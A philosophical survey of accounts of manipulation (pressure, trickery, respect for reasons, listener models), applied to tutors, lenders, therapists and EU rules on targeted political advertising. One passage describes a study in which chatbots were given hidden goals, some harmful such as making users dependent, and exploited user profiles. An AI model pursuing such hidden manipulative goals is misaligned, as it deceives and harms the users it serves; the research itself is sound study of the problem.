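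Hiding something on purpose also requires knowledge of the listener, because the speaker has to predict what the listener will notice. The surgeon relies on patients not thinking about the other figure. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum tie manipulation more closely to this knowledge. Their definition of online manipulation adds that the influencer works on people "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities", which is hard to do without some idea of who has them.

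### Pressure

Some philosophers understand manipulation as pressure, and their best examples are nagging and guilt trips. In their 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced he needs it, but he takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. He could have refused, though it would have been awkward. Faden, Beauchamp and King count such cases, which lie between rational persuasion and coercion, as manipulation.

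Joel Feinberg puts ways of getting people to act on a spectrum of force from physical compulsion to simple requests, with manipulation milder than coercion. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver say coercion begins when incentives are so strong that one could not reasonably expect any rational person to resist them. Marcia Baron also describes forms of manipulation that seem to work by pressure.

On this view, the surgeon isn't manipulating the patient when she gives the survival rate, because he faces no penalty for refusing. She would come closer to manipulation if she sighed when he hesitated or reminded him how much trouble she had taken to find him a bed.

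The pressure account leaves out trickery, though, so it fails as a complete definition of manipulation. Shakespeare's Iago ruins Othello mainly by feeding him false suspicions, not by pressuring him. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most proponents of the account claim only that some manipulation consists of pressure. On their view, pressure short of coercion is sufficient for manipulation but not necessary.

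Even the weaker claim may be too strong. A landlord who truthfully tells an applicant that someone else will take the flat on Friday pressures her to decide, but he also gives her information she would want.

The doctor can instead use the same listener model to remove some of the pressure. If he knows that his patient hates to disappoint people, he can say in advance that he won't mind a refusal. The pressure account also seems to require less knowledge of the listener than the other accounts do. A teenager can nag almost any parent without studying them first, because most people eventually get tired of saying no.

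Kligman and Culver's stricter definition requires a listener model, though possibly a false one, because their manipulator applies pressure to "what he presumes to be the manipulable features" of the other person's motivation. Joel Rudinow similarly requires the manipulator to play on a supposed weakness, a condition discussed in a later section.

### Trickery or pressure, or no definition at all

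Trickery explains the case of Iago and pressure explains the case of the teenager, so an obvious solution is to define manipulation as either one. Rudinow proposed a definition of this type in 1978, and several philosophers have followed him. Kenton and colleagues took a similar approach to AI systems that use language, counting an influence as manipulative if it bypasses reason, tricks the person or pressures her. They argued that a broader definition leads to safer designs, but conceded that theirs might be too broad.

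Patricia Greenspan instead sees manipulation as combining elements of coercion and deception. Many manipulators do use both, such as someone who applies peer pressure and exaggerates how much the other person's friends will disapprove. But teenagers can press a friend to smoke without telling him anything false, and a swindler can misdirect someone without pressuring her. Greenspan's account has trouble with these cases, while a definition that requires only one of the two elements covers them easily.

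An either-or definition does not settle the surgeon's case by itself. She applies no pressure, so the answer depends on whether choosing a true statement for its effect can be trickery, which the next section discusses. The definition also does not explain why people use the same word for things as different as pressure and trickery. The encyclopedia says we should accept that there is no explanation only after a serious attempt to find one, and then reluctantly.

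Klenk also sees practical problems. A disclaimer might address hidden influence but not pressure, so developers who promise a system that does not manipulate would have to say each time which kind of manipulation they mean. Each part of the definition also brings its own false positives. For instance, if hidden influence is enough for manipulation, then every harmless hidden influence counts as manipulation. Elsewhere, Klenk argues that a single account based on the manipulator's negligence does better. The false positives are a serious problem, but the need to specify the kind of manipulation seems manageable, since a developer can write one rule against hidden influence and another against nagging.

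Others doubt that any definition will work. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, quote Baron's remark that manipulation is "too varied" and Kligman and Culver's view that analysing the concept is a "fruitless endeavour". Baron, Kligman and Culver are also cited above for the pressure account, which is another reason not to read that account as a complete definition.

Felicia Ackerman uses William Alston's idea of *combinatorial vagueness* to explain the difficulty. People associate manipulation with features such as deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and playing on non-rational impulses. No single feature is necessary or sufficient to make an influence manipulative, and no one can say exactly which combinations are sufficient.

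Shlomo Cohen reaches a similar conclusion in *An Elusive Concept* (2025). The chapter reviews attempts to explain manipulation by comparing it with rational persuasion, deception and coercion, and finds none of them adequate, alone or combined. Cohen proposes that an influence is more or less manipulative depending on how closely it resembles clear cases of manipulation. He thinks the metaphor of operating a person like a machine unites these cases. An influence fits the metaphor better if the influencer gets into the target's head, exploits her psychological vulnerabilities, is not transparent or affects her in ways she does not want. It also matters how far the influence departs from what people would expect in the situation.

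By these standards the surgeon is somewhere in the middle. She exploits a known quirk of human judgement without saying so. But the patient may be glad he had the operation, and people may expect a surgeon to be reassuring. If she gave both figures and explained why, she would be further from the clear cases of manipulation, even though she would know just as much about her patients.

Cohen's account also gives the speaker's model of the listener a larger role than the others do. Two salesmen might make the same pitch, one from a script and the other because he has worked out what this customer is insecure about. Cohen can say that the second is more manipulative because he is exploiting what he found out about the customer. In a borderline case, that difference could decide whether the pitch counts as manipulation.

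If manipulation has no common feature, there may also be no single reason why it is wrong. Jongepier and Klenk suggest looking at each kind separately, since sulking to get one's way and comforting a friend might both count as manipulation and still deserve different judgements. They think manipulation can be studied even if its boundaries are vague, just as geologists study mountains without an exact rule for when a hill becomes one.

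Vague boundaries make it difficult to detect manipulation automatically. Developers already use *text classifiers*, programs that sort writing into categories, to find hate speech, and they might try to build one for manipulation. Klenk doubts that it would be reliable. The sentence "you promised to give it to me!" could be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation, and he argues that one probably has to know why the speaker said it to tell which.

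## Accounts that define it by the influencer's aim or respect for reason

Whether "you promised to give it to me!" is part of a guilt trip may depend on what the speaker is trying to do. Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, describes two fathers who make their daughters feel guilty. The first resembles the father in the previous section, who tells his daughter that her trip will make her parents sick with fear, except that this father's real objection is the cost. The second discovers that his daughter has embezzled money from her employer, and he spends a weekend telling her that it was wrong and that she should return it. Both daughters do what their fathers want. Barnhill counts only the first father as a manipulator, because he causes guilt that he thinks is excessive, while the second causes guilt that he thinks his daughter ought to feel. The two men might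 know the same things about how their daughters respond to reproach.

### Trickery

Barnhill takes this explanation from a 1996 paper by Noggle, who compares a manipulator to someone adjusting another person's psychological levers for belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting. Ideally, people attend to beliefs that are true and relevant, want to do what they think they have most reason to do, and feel emotions that draw their attention to what matters. Noggle defines manipulative action as the attempt to move a lever away from the setting the manipulator considers ideal for that person. Philosophers call this a *trickery* account. Deception is one kind of trickery, since a liar moves the belief lever.

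Noggle does not object to emotional appeals as such. Someone who describes starving children vividly, so that the listener feels as sad as their suffering warrants, moves the lever of emotion towards its ideal. He calls this "non-rational counselling". His account therefore gives a clearer answer about the surgeon than most accounts based on means. When she quotes the true survival rate, she is counselling her patient if she aims to correct an exaggerated fear, and manipulating him if she aims to make him less afraid than he should be.

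Barnhill gives another pair of cases in which the means stay the same. Someone selling a house bakes cookies before a viewing because the smell makes visitors more inclined to buy. A baker puts fresh cookies in an open window for a similar reason. Barnhill thinks that only the house seller manipulates people, because the smell of cookies is a poor motive for buying a house but an acceptable one for buying cookies.

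Claudia Mills gives a narrower account, in which manipulators knowingly offer bad reasons disguised as good ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her remark that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so that a bad reason may work as well as a good one. Her account fits the swindler, whose promise that 1,000 pounds will become 2,000 would be an excellent reason to buy the shares if it were true. Barnhill points out that it does not fit the house seller, who offers no disguised bad reason.

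Trickery accounts struggle to explain pressure because a nagging teenager need not cause any false belief or inappropriate emotion. In his 2025 book on manipulation, Noggle therefore widens his account to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake. He counts *akrasia*, acting against one's own better judgement, as a mistake. A parent acts akratically if she thinks she shouldn't buy a phone but buys it after a month of nagging. But another parent might sensibly decide that quiet evenings are worth the price of a phone. She has not acted akratically, so Noggle would apparently have to deny that the teenager manipulated her. In the encyclopedia entry, which he also wrote, Noggle leaves open whether his claim about pressure will convince people and refers to Cohen's doubts.

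Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* offers a different counterexample. A politician does not care about the environment but notices that voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it, and they elect her. Klenk thinks she manipulates them, although she does not try to make their beliefs or emotions fall short of any ideal. But Noggle could probably explain this case. Voters choose a candidate as well as a policy, and these voters presumably come to believe that she shares their concern. If she wants them to believe that, she is trying to give them a false belief about herself. If she tells them that she is indifferent but will do as they ask, it is hard to see how she has manipulated anyone.

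### Whose ideals count

Defenders of trickery accounts disagree about whether the salesman who sincerely believes in the shares is manipulating. Noggle's 1996 account and Mills's both imply that he is not. According to the encyclopedia, Jason Hanna applies an objective standard, on which influence is manipulative only if the belief or reason is in fact faulty, whatever the salesman thinks of it. Barnhill suggests that people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently.

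A comparison with lying supports using the influencer's own standard. A geography teacher in 1900 who taught that the continents had never moved was mistaken but not lying, and it would be odd to say that he manipulated his class. Hanna can agree about this teacher, because he defines manipulation as the intentional use of *non-rational* means that make someone's deliberation worse, and the teacher may have offered his pupils the best evidence available at the time.

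Fanatics are harder for Noggle and Mills to deal with. A cult recruiter might flatter lonely newcomers and keep them away from their families, sincerely believing that he is leading them to the truth and to the devotion it deserves. By his own standard he is moving every lever towards its ideal, so he would be a counsellor on Noggle's 1996 account, but most people would call him a manipulator. Noggle could reply that the recruiter probably knows, as most people do, that nobody should settle their beliefs while cut off from everyone who disagrees. This reply covers many recruiters, but not one who sincerely rejects that ideal too.

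If the influencer's own standard is the right one, the swindler knows something about the shares that the salesman doesn't, but both know the same things about the pupil. If the salesman saw the company's accounts and carried on selling, he would become a manipulator, even though he had learned nothing new about the pupil. On Hanna's objective standard, even the salesman's beliefs about the shares don't settle whether he is manipulating the pupil.

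In another of Klenk's cases, knowledge of the subject is harder to separate from knowledge of the listener. Kelly wants Bart to vote for a candidate whom, Klenk supposes, the evidence strongly favours. Bart trusts none of the sources of that evidence, and the information he does trust favours the opponent. So Kelly appeals to Bart's fondness for donkeys, the symbol of the candidate's party. This moves Bart towards the ideal for belief if that ideal is truth, but away from it if the ideal is to believe what one's own evidence supports, as Kelly himself thinks. Klenk is unsure whether this is manipulation. To apply Kelly's ideal, an influencer has to know what evidence Bart has and whom he trusts, but an honest friend would need to know the same things to work out how to get Bart to trust a better source.

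### Well-meant manipulation

Barnhill describes a patient who stubbornly refuses heart medicine that would greatly reduce his chances of another heart attack. A nurse asks him flirtatiously whether he is going to make her beg, and he smiles and takes the medicine. Barnhill counts this as manipulation. If she is right, manipulators need not aim to harm their listeners or to gain anything at their expense.

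Trickery accounts can allow for this because they concern the patient's state of mind, which may be faulty even if the medicine does him good. The nurse gets him to take it to please her, though she presumably thinks he should take it for the sake of his heart. Klenk objects that well-meaning influencers do not aim at the faulty state. His example is a school cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where pupils are most likely to pick it up. The manager wants them to eat it, and Klenk argues that if they choose it for a poor reason, that is at most a side effect the manager accepts.

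This objection seems to overlook that the pupils' response to where the food is placed is one of the steps in the manager's plan. The nurse similarly needs the patient to want to please her. On Noggle's 1996 account, whether they are manipulating anyone then depends on whether they consider these bad grounds for the choice. A manager who thinks position is as good a way as any to choose lunch would not be a manipulator. Klenk would resist this conclusion, because he thinks a manager who wanted pupils to choose badly would be no more manipulative than one who just wanted them to eat more salad.

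Manipulation may be wrong even when it is well meant. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner, and Irving manipulates her when she is tempted to go back. He probably did the right thing on balance, but it would have been better to help her without manipulating her. This suggests that his manipulation was what philosophers call *pro tanto* wrong, even though it protected her own decision. An act is *pro tanto* wrong if there is a real moral reason against it that other considerations can outweigh.

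*Evaluating Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) gives two arguments that manipulation is wrong. The Kantian argument is that manipulation disrespects people by depriving them of agency and insulting their dignity. The welfare argument is that it displaces the choices of the people whose lives are at stake. The welfare argument is weaker against the nurse, who probably knows more about heart medicine than her patient does. The Kantian argument still applies to her, because it does not depend on who is the better judge of his health.

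Some philosophers deny that manipulation is wrong in itself. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that it is not even pro tanto wrong, because no wrong-making feature, such as deception or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. But Cohen uses the word broadly and, according to the encyclopedia, includes calming a person's insecurities by non-rational means so that a social occasion goes smoothly. Someone who reserves "manipulation" for influence that is commonly thought to wrong the listener would not include this, so part of the disagreement is verbal. Sophie Gibert argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong only because it infringes some other right. On her view, anyone who objects to what the nurse did has to say which of the patient's rights the nurse infringed. A later section returns to these questions for an AI tutor that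 manipulates its pupils for their own good.

### Respect for the listener's reasons

*Defining Manipulation* (2025) instead defines manipulation as influence that does not respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. Several philosophers have tried to say more exactly what such respect requires.

Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. We can apply this by asking what the influencer would have said if the facts had been different. The tutor teaches that the price ends at 75 because it does, and he would have taught 80 if the sum had come to 80. The swindler would have praised the shares whatever their prospects. Both could give the same answers about how the pupil thinks. Gorin does not require the manipulator to bypass the listener's rationality, and the swindler does not need to.

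Massimo Renzo gives the listener's rationality a larger role. The encyclopedia reports that he wrote in 2025 that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. The manipulator does this by exploiting her ability to reason, as when the swindler relies on the pupil to work out correctly that she should invest if her money will double. Renzo thinks this is a special way of using a person, because it turns her own agency against her. Even if an influencer means well and manipulates Tonya into achieving her own goal, Renzo argues, the influencer has made her success his end and is imposing that end on her, so he isn't treating her as free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

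Both accounts need to specify which reasons matter, and the encyclopedia notes that there are many candidates. In one of Barnhill's fictional cases, a political adviser sincerely tells a president that invading a country will help him win re-election. The adviser is helping the president respond to his reasons if only his own interests count, but is helping him ignore moral reasons if those count too. Barnhill does not think the adviser manipulates the president. She excludes the case by adding a condition to Noggle's definition, which then covers only faults that typically work against a person's interests or are likely to do so in the circumstances.

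On Klenk's own account, manipulators want to have some effect on the listener and are indifferent to whether their method reveals reasons to her, but they need not want her to make a mistake. The encyclopedia attributes a similar idea to Marcia Baron, who thinks a manipulator may simply want someone to do something and be reckless about how he gets her to do it. Kate Manne goes further with the example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks are neglecting her. The presents make them feel guilty, and Manne thinks Joan may be manipulating them without consciously intending to.

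Indifference in this sense is compatible with wishing the listener well, so Klenk can explain the nurse and the cafeteria manager without showing that either wants anyone to choose badly. A person can also respect someone's reasons without caring much about her. Klenk's example is a marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine but need not care about his readers' goals. On this account, whether he manipulates them depends on why he chose that means of influence, so the account combines the influencer's means with his motives.

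### The sincere but careless teacher

Suppose the tutor is tired. He knows that the pupil will believe almost anything he says firmly, so he tells her firmly that the price ends at 75 and turns to the next page. He believes what he says and wants her to have a true belief. He would have given her a different answer if the sum had come out differently.

Noggle's account would clear the tutor unless the tutor thinks that a belief the student doesn't understand falls short of the ideal. His answer tracks the facts, so he passes the simple test suggested above for Gorin's account. Renzo's account does not obviously apply, since the tutor does not intend to interfere with her reasoning. But on Klenk's account he is close to being a manipulator, because he spoke firmly to get her to accept the answer, without considering whether this would help her see why it was right.

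That verdict could be too harsh, because people learn a great deal by taking someone's word. Klenk can soften it. He says a method reveals reasons if it makes a person more likely to act, think or feel in the way her reasons support because she recognises those reasons. If the pupil has good grounds for trusting the tutor about arithmetic, his word is a reason to believe the answer is 75. A history teacher who tells a class the date of a battle may give them the same kind of reason. The tired tutor is worse if he would have relied on his firm voice whether or not the pupil had grounds for trusting him.

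A teacher may also be careless in a more ordinary way. He tries to explain the sum, but he has not prepared, and his explanation is muddled. Klenk used to call manipulation "careless" influence but now prefers "indifferent", partly because manipulators often plan their tactics with great care. The muddled teacher is not indifferent to the pupil's reasons. However, the formal definition in *Interpersonal Manipulation* seems to count him as a manipulator. To avoid manipulation under that definition, an influencer must choose a method that would in fact reveal reasons to the listener, and his explanation does not. This can hardly be the intended result, so the better definition is the informal one Klenk uses throughout the paper, which describes manipulators as people who do not care about revealing reasons.

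### Influence without intentions

Klenk borrows a case from Harry Brignull in which software tests different versions of a web page and automatically adopts the one that sells the most. The winning page may contain a *dark pattern*, a design that misleads users or wears them down. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the site's owner wanted more sales and the software only compared the results.

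The accounts differ in how much of a mind they require the influencer to have.

| Account | What the influencer must intend | What the influencer must believe |
|---|---|---|
| Mills | To change someone's mind with bad reasons | That the reasons are bad |
| Noggle (1996) | To make a belief, desire or emotion fall short of its ideal | What the ideal is |
| Hanna | To use a non-rational means of influence | Nothing about whether it makes deliberation worse |
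| Renzo | To interfere with someone's response to her reasons | Something about what her reasons are |
| Klenk, on the reading for machines | Nothing, if the influence has a function | Nothing |

Hanna's account is easier to apply to a machine than Noggle's because its standard is objective, so nobody has to find out what the machine believes. But Hanna's account still requires an intention. Klenk avoids that requirement by looking at functions. A video site's "watch next" button, for example, might have the function of keeping people watching. On Klenk's account, if its function is not to reveal reasons for watching, the influence is manipulative, whatever anyone intended.

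The encyclopedia lists other proposals for such cases, namely that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, that their influence is merely "manipulation-like", or that it is manipulative because the designers took too little care to prevent it. In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) would rather stop describing the problem as manipulation, because standard accounts presuppose an intention or attitude that is often missing when an algorithm selects what people see. Graff bases the complaint instead on autonomy, which he takes to require the capacity to act for genuine reasons. Graff and Klenk have much the same objection, that the algorithm moves people without giving them reasons, but they disagree about whether to call it manipulation.

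Klenk admits a risk that the functional reading would count all generative AI as manipulative. A system whose only function is to predict the next word does not have the function of revealing reasons, even when it produces a correct proof. One reply is that Klenk's account covers only influence directed at some goal, and predicting the next word is not a way of influencing anybody. But this reply would not apply to a system that a company trained to increase sales.

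Klenk suggests comparing what a system says with what it would have said if it had aimed to reveal reasons. A large gap would be a sign of indifference. The tracking test for the tutor and the swindler can also apply to a machine. Someone could give an investment program the accounts of a sound company and then those of a failing one, and see whether its advice changes. A program that recommends the shares in both cases is not responding to the reasons for and against buying them. Passing the test would not prove that a program respects its users' reasons, since the tired tutor also passes.

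### Teaching and indoctrination

Philosophers of education have had a similar dispute about what makes something teaching. Vance Kasten's 1980 paper "Manipulation and Teaching" connected the two subjects. According to the encyclopedia, he thought that manipulation occurs when someone misleads a person so that what she does differs in kind from what she intends to do. The pupil who buys the worthless shares intends to invest her money but is really giving it away. When she works through the sum with 80, she is checking the lesson, as she intends.

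In a well-known account of teaching, Israel Scheffler argued in *The Language of Education* (1960) that a teacher must do more than get someone to believe something. At some points at least, the teacher must submit to the pupil's understanding, independent judgement and demand for reasons. The teacher must also try to get the pupil to believe the conclusion for the same reasons that persuade the teacher, as far as the pupil can grasp them.

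This is close to Klenk's idea of revealing reasons, but Scheffler adds that the reasons must be the teacher's own. The politician who gives voters environmental arguments that do not move her would not meet this condition. Keith Dowding's conditions for democratic persuasion also rule out appealing to reasons the persuader does not accept. The tutor meets Scheffler's condition when he sets the exercise, provided he would listen if the pupil gave a different answer. His willingness to listen does not depend on how well he can predict her.

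Teaching that fails to respect the pupil's judgement may be *indoctrination*. Philosophers have tried to identify indoctrination by its method, content or outcome, or by the teacher's intention. Each criterion is hard to apply to the teaching of small children, who have to learn many things before they can assess them.

The methods people most often associate with indoctrination are drilling pupils and discouraging questions. But parents teach a three-year-old to stay out of the road by repeating it in a stern voice, and few people would call that indoctrination. Schools have also taught multiplication tables by drill for generations. An indoctrinator might instead hold lively discussions after choosing which arguments the class will hear.

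Antony Flew focused on the content of what is taught, and associated indoctrination with beliefs that are false or that nobody knows to be true. This helps explain why people worry more about lessons in religion and politics than about lessons in arithmetic. But suppose a biology teacher presents evolution in a way that leaves her pupils unwilling to look at evidence against any detail of it. She seems to be indoctrinating them even though evolution is true. Flew's criterion also makes it hard to say whether parents are indoctrinating a toddler when they teach that hitting is wrong, since philosophers disagree about whether anyone can know that a moral claim is true.

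In *Indoctrination and Education* (1972), Ivan Snook argued that someone indoctrinates pupils if he teaches them with the intention that they believe something regardless of the evidence. Thomas Green had earlier suggested that teachers indoctrinate when they care whether a pupil reaches the right answer but not whether she reaches it for good reasons. By Green's test, which resembles Klenk's indifference, the tired tutor may be indoctrinating his pupil in a small way, but by Snook's he isn't unless he wants her to keep believing the answer is 75 even if someone proves him wrong.

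The parents of the three-year-old seem to fail Snook's test. They want her to believe that the road is dangerous even if she ran across it unharmed yesterday. A natural defence is that they want this only until she can judge traffic for herself. R. M. Hare similarly held that in moral upbringing, indoctrination begins when adults try to stop children from learning to think for themselves. This defence seems right for the parents, but a sect could also promise to explain everything when its children are older, and for years it would be hard to tell whether it meant to.

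Intention is also a poor guide if the teacher was taught the same way. A man who grew up in a closed community and now teaches there might think he presents the evidence fairly, yet leave out every serious objection because he has never heard one. He does not intend anyone to ignore evidence, but his pupils may end up unable to question what he taught them.

In a 2009 essay, Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena connect indoctrination with closed-mindedness, in which a person is so attached to a belief that she cannot give due weight to reasons against it. This could explain what is wrong here, because a teacher's sincerity does not make an education acceptable if it leaves the pupils closed-minded. But the outcome also depends on the pupil. One child might leave a fair-minded class as a dogmatist because of her temperament, while another might grow up in the closed community and reject everything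 she learned there. With a three-year-old, nobody will know the outcome for years.

Klenk accepts that parents may often manipulate their young children, because they want the children to do something and don't take care to lay out the reasons. He adds that this becomes less acceptable as children become better able to judge for themselves. Adults' capacity to judge also varies. A frightened patient, for example, may follow an argument less well than usual. Dowding and Oprea complain that many philosophical accounts of manipulation overlook how far real people fall short of the rational ideal.

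Scheffler's qualification, that the pupil should share the teacher's reasons as far as she can grasp them, allows for these differences. It also requires the teacher to find out what she can grasp. If a father explained stopping distances to a three-year-old, he would be giving her his real reasons, but she couldn't understand them. He might do better to roll a toy car towards a toy figure and ask her what will happen if the car can't stop. He needs to know something about how she thinks to choose that demonstration.

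## Accounts on which knowledge of the listener does matter

A lender runs an online advertisement that truthfully offers cash within the hour and gives the interest rate. Over a day, he shows it to everyone in the city. A second lender runs the same advertisement, but he has worked out which people gamble and have just lost money, and he shows it only to them, at two in the morning. Both lenders want to sell loans, but many people would say that only the second is manipulating anyone.

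The tutor who turned swindler had the same knowledge throughout but used it differently. The lenders seem to show the reverse, because they share the same words and aim, but only one of them knows who is desperate. Both results can be true. A listener model may affect whether someone is manipulating without settling it, just as a rectangle's width affects its area without fixing it.

Someone who thinks knowledge is irrelevant can reply that the lenders also behave differently, since the second chooses his customers and when to approach them. Suppose the first lender buys the same list of gamblers but never uses it. His advertisement still reaches some of them at two in the morning by chance, but he isn't manipulating them. This suggests that manipulation depends on using the list rather than having it. The reply is a good one, but anyone who makes it must accept that the second lender needed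 the list, or at least a guess at what was in it, to do what he did.

### Playing on a weakness

Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition of manipulation depends partly on the listener model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he began with three ways of manipulating someone: deception, pressure and playing on a supposed weakness. He then decided that pressure is manipulative only if the influencer directs it at some supposed weakness that will leave the other person unable to resist. His final definition therefore drops pressure as a separate category and covers only deception and "playing upon a supposed weakness".

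On this definition, manipulating someone without deceiving them requires a model of the listener. Suppose a landlord truthfully tells an applicant that someone else will take the flat on Friday. If he would tell any applicant this, he is informing her. But if he says it because he thinks she panics at deadlines and will sign whatever he puts in front of her, he is playing on what he believes is a weakness, even if his words are the same.

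He has attempted to manipulate her even if his belief about her is false and deadlines leave her calm. Keeping true information from him would make him fail more often, but it would not stop him from trying.

The phrase "playing upon" also has to exclude good teaching. Suppose the pupil loses heart after two wrong answers. Her tutor knows this, so he begins with a problem she will get right. He has let a supposed weakness guide him, but he does not seem to be playing on it. One test is whether the influencer's plan depends on the weakness. If the pupil stopped losing heart so easily, the lesson would go at least as well. If gamblers stopped being desperate after a loss, the second lender would sell fewer loans. Both men need to know about a weakness, but only the lender's plan depends on it. On this reading of Rudinow, one kind of manipulation requires a listener model, but it counts as manipulation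 because the influencer relies on the weakness.

What counts as a weakness is less clear. According to the encyclopedia, the trickery view suggests that less intellectually sophisticated people are especially vulnerable, while the pressure view suggests that people in financial, social or emotional desperation are. The gamblers may ordinarily reason as well as anyone. Manipulators can also create a weakness, as when someone persuades a woman to doubt her own judgement and so makes his next attempt to manipulate her easier.

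### Targeting one person

Shops charge 9.99 instead of 10 because shoppers tend to read the price as nearer to 9. In 1999, the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar called the exploitation of such habits "market manipulation". This requires only a general model of the listener. In "Digital Market Manipulation" (2014), the legal scholar Ryan Calo argued that online firms can go much further, because they study individual customers and control what each of them sees. They can find out when a person is vulnerable, and may even be able to make them so.

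Individual targeting also removes a defence. Shoppers can warn each other about prices ending in 99, but nobody else sees a page that a firm arranges for one customer. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, similarly observe that people cannot easily notice or contest an environment that someone has adjusted to them. They draw on Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, whose definition of online manipulation mentions targeting vulnerabilities. Shen and colleagues list hiddenness, exploited vulnerabilities and personal targeting as features of manipulation, but they do not require all three. In their view, tailoring makes manipulation especially troubling, which is a weaker claim than that tailoring makes an influence manipulative.

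The design of their experiment shows why the weaker claim is safer. In it, 1,035 people filled in a questionnaire on things like their values and personality and then asked a chatbot for everyday advice. Some chatbots had a hidden harmful goal, such as making the user dependent, some had a hidden goal meant to benefit the user, and some had no hidden goal. In each group, some chatbots received the user's profile and others did not. So chatbots with a harmful goal and chatbots with no hidden goal received the same kind of profile. If a user is lonely and introverted, a chatbot with a harmful goal might use her introversion to present itself as the only one she can turn to, while an honest one might use it to suggest a small club instead of a large party. A later section covers how much such tailoring adds to persuasion.

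People often object more to how a firm learned something than to what it knows. Suppose the second lender secretly followed the gamblers from site to site for months. The tracking looks wrong, but it isn't what makes his advertisement manipulative. If the gamblers had told him about their losses, he would still be exploiting their desperation. And if he had tracked them to keep the advertisement away from them, he would have invaded their privacy without manipulating anyone. But secret tracking makes it harder for a gambler to guess why the advertisement has appeared, and on the hidden-influence account that could affect whether the advertisement counts as manipulative.

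### Power that nobody uses

Another argument is that the knowledge is objectionable even if nobody acts on it. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes with him, because the slave lives at the master's mercy. Pettit calls this *domination*, which means the power to interfere in someone's choices without being forced to consider that person's interests. He counts manipulation as a form of interference.

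Pettit's theory is about power in general, but it extends easily to listener models. Suppose a man knows exactly which words would get the pupil to hand over her savings. He can speak to her whenever he likes, and nobody would stop him or find out. He is fond of her and never says the words. On the republican view, she still depends on his goodwill, and if she knew this, she would have a reason to keep him happy.

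The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2022) has made the related argument that the "information and power asymmetries" between platforms and their users seem to require some clear legal prohibitions on tracking and profiling.

If the argument works, holding a one-sided model of a listener can wrong her before anyone tries to influence her. This does not show that the model makes any influence manipulative, since the man in the example has not influenced the pupil at all. The argument also fails to separate the teacher from the manipulator, because a tutor with the same knowledge and freedom would dominate the pupil too, however well he taught.

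Knowledge gives someone this kind of power only in the right circumstances. The encyclopedia notes that manipulation can tempt the weak as well as the strong, and quotes Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, who suggests that prisoners may manipulate as a low-key way of fighting back. A prisoner might study a guard for years and know him far better than the guard knows him, but the guard still has the keys. How reliably the knowledge works also matters. Unlike a slave facing a beating, the pupil can refuse to buy shares, and no real listener model supplies words that always persuade. A republican could answer that a good chance of success is enough. But if even a modest chance were enough, most parents and close friends would have this power over each other, so the argument depends heavily on whether anything checks the power.

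### The therapist

A patient tells her therapist that she is terrified of people leaving her and ashamed of her debts. He knows more about her weaknesses than the second lender knows about any gambler's, and she knows almost nothing about him. If one-sided knowledge were wrong in itself, therapy would wrong nearly every patient. The difference seems to be that she agreed to tell him and that he owes her certain duties.

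Her agreement makes it acceptable for the therapist to have the knowledge, but not to use it however he likes. Suppose she no longer needs treatment, and he keeps her paying by hinting that she will be alone again if she stops. He obtained his knowledge honestly, but he is manipulating her with it. Now suppose her cousin reads the therapist's notes without permission, then tactfully avoids talking about money at dinner. He has wronged her by reading them, but his tact is not manipulation. Whether each man manipulates her depends on how he uses his knowledge, which is a separate question from how he obtained it.

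Patricia Greenspan's explanation of why manipulation is wrong fits the therapist's case well. She thinks immoral manipulation violates the terms of the relationship between the two people, and those terms vary. A stranger who told the patient that she might be lonely without therapy would be making a clumsy remark, but the therapist would be using against her what she had told him in order to get better. Sophie Gibert would look for a right that the therapist infringed. The obvious candidate is the patient's right that he use what she tells him only for her treatment. That right would also forbid him to sell his notes, so Gibert can say it exists independently of any rule against manipulation.

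The therapist's duties also partly answer the republican argument. If the patient can leave and complain, and his profession can stop him practising, he has to take account of her interests, even though he knows just as much about her. But these checks work only if someone can tell when he breaks the rules. Outsiders can't easily judge conversations in a therapist's office, and the patient may not notice the manipulation herself. Where checks are this weak and the influencer needs the knowledge less than a therapist does, limiting it becomes more attractive.

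### European limits on targeting

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) applies such limits to political advertising. According to the European Commission, it has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Article 18 covers online political advertisements that someone targets or delivers with the help of personal data, and permits this only on three conditions:

- The organisation responsible for the data collected them from the person herself.
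- She gave explicit consent to their use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
- The targeting involves no profiling with special categories of data, such as data on health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation.

The first condition concerns how the advertiser obtained the knowledge. The second works like the patient's consent, since agreeing to one use does not mean agreeing to another. The third applies even if she consents. Article 18 also forbids using a person's data for targeting if the organisation knows with reasonable certainty that the person is at least a year below voting age. Parties may still send newsletters to their members and subscribers, as long as they do not use personal data to decide which of them receive which message.

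The preamble to the regulation extends the third condition to guesses. If a party infers from a woman's browsing that she is Catholic and targets her on that basis, the inference counts as sensitive profiling whether or not it is true. As in Rudinow's definition, a false model of the listener is enough. Article 19 makes the relationship less one-sided by requiring that people who see a targeted advertisement can find out which groups the advertiser aimed at, what kinds of data it used and whether it used AI.

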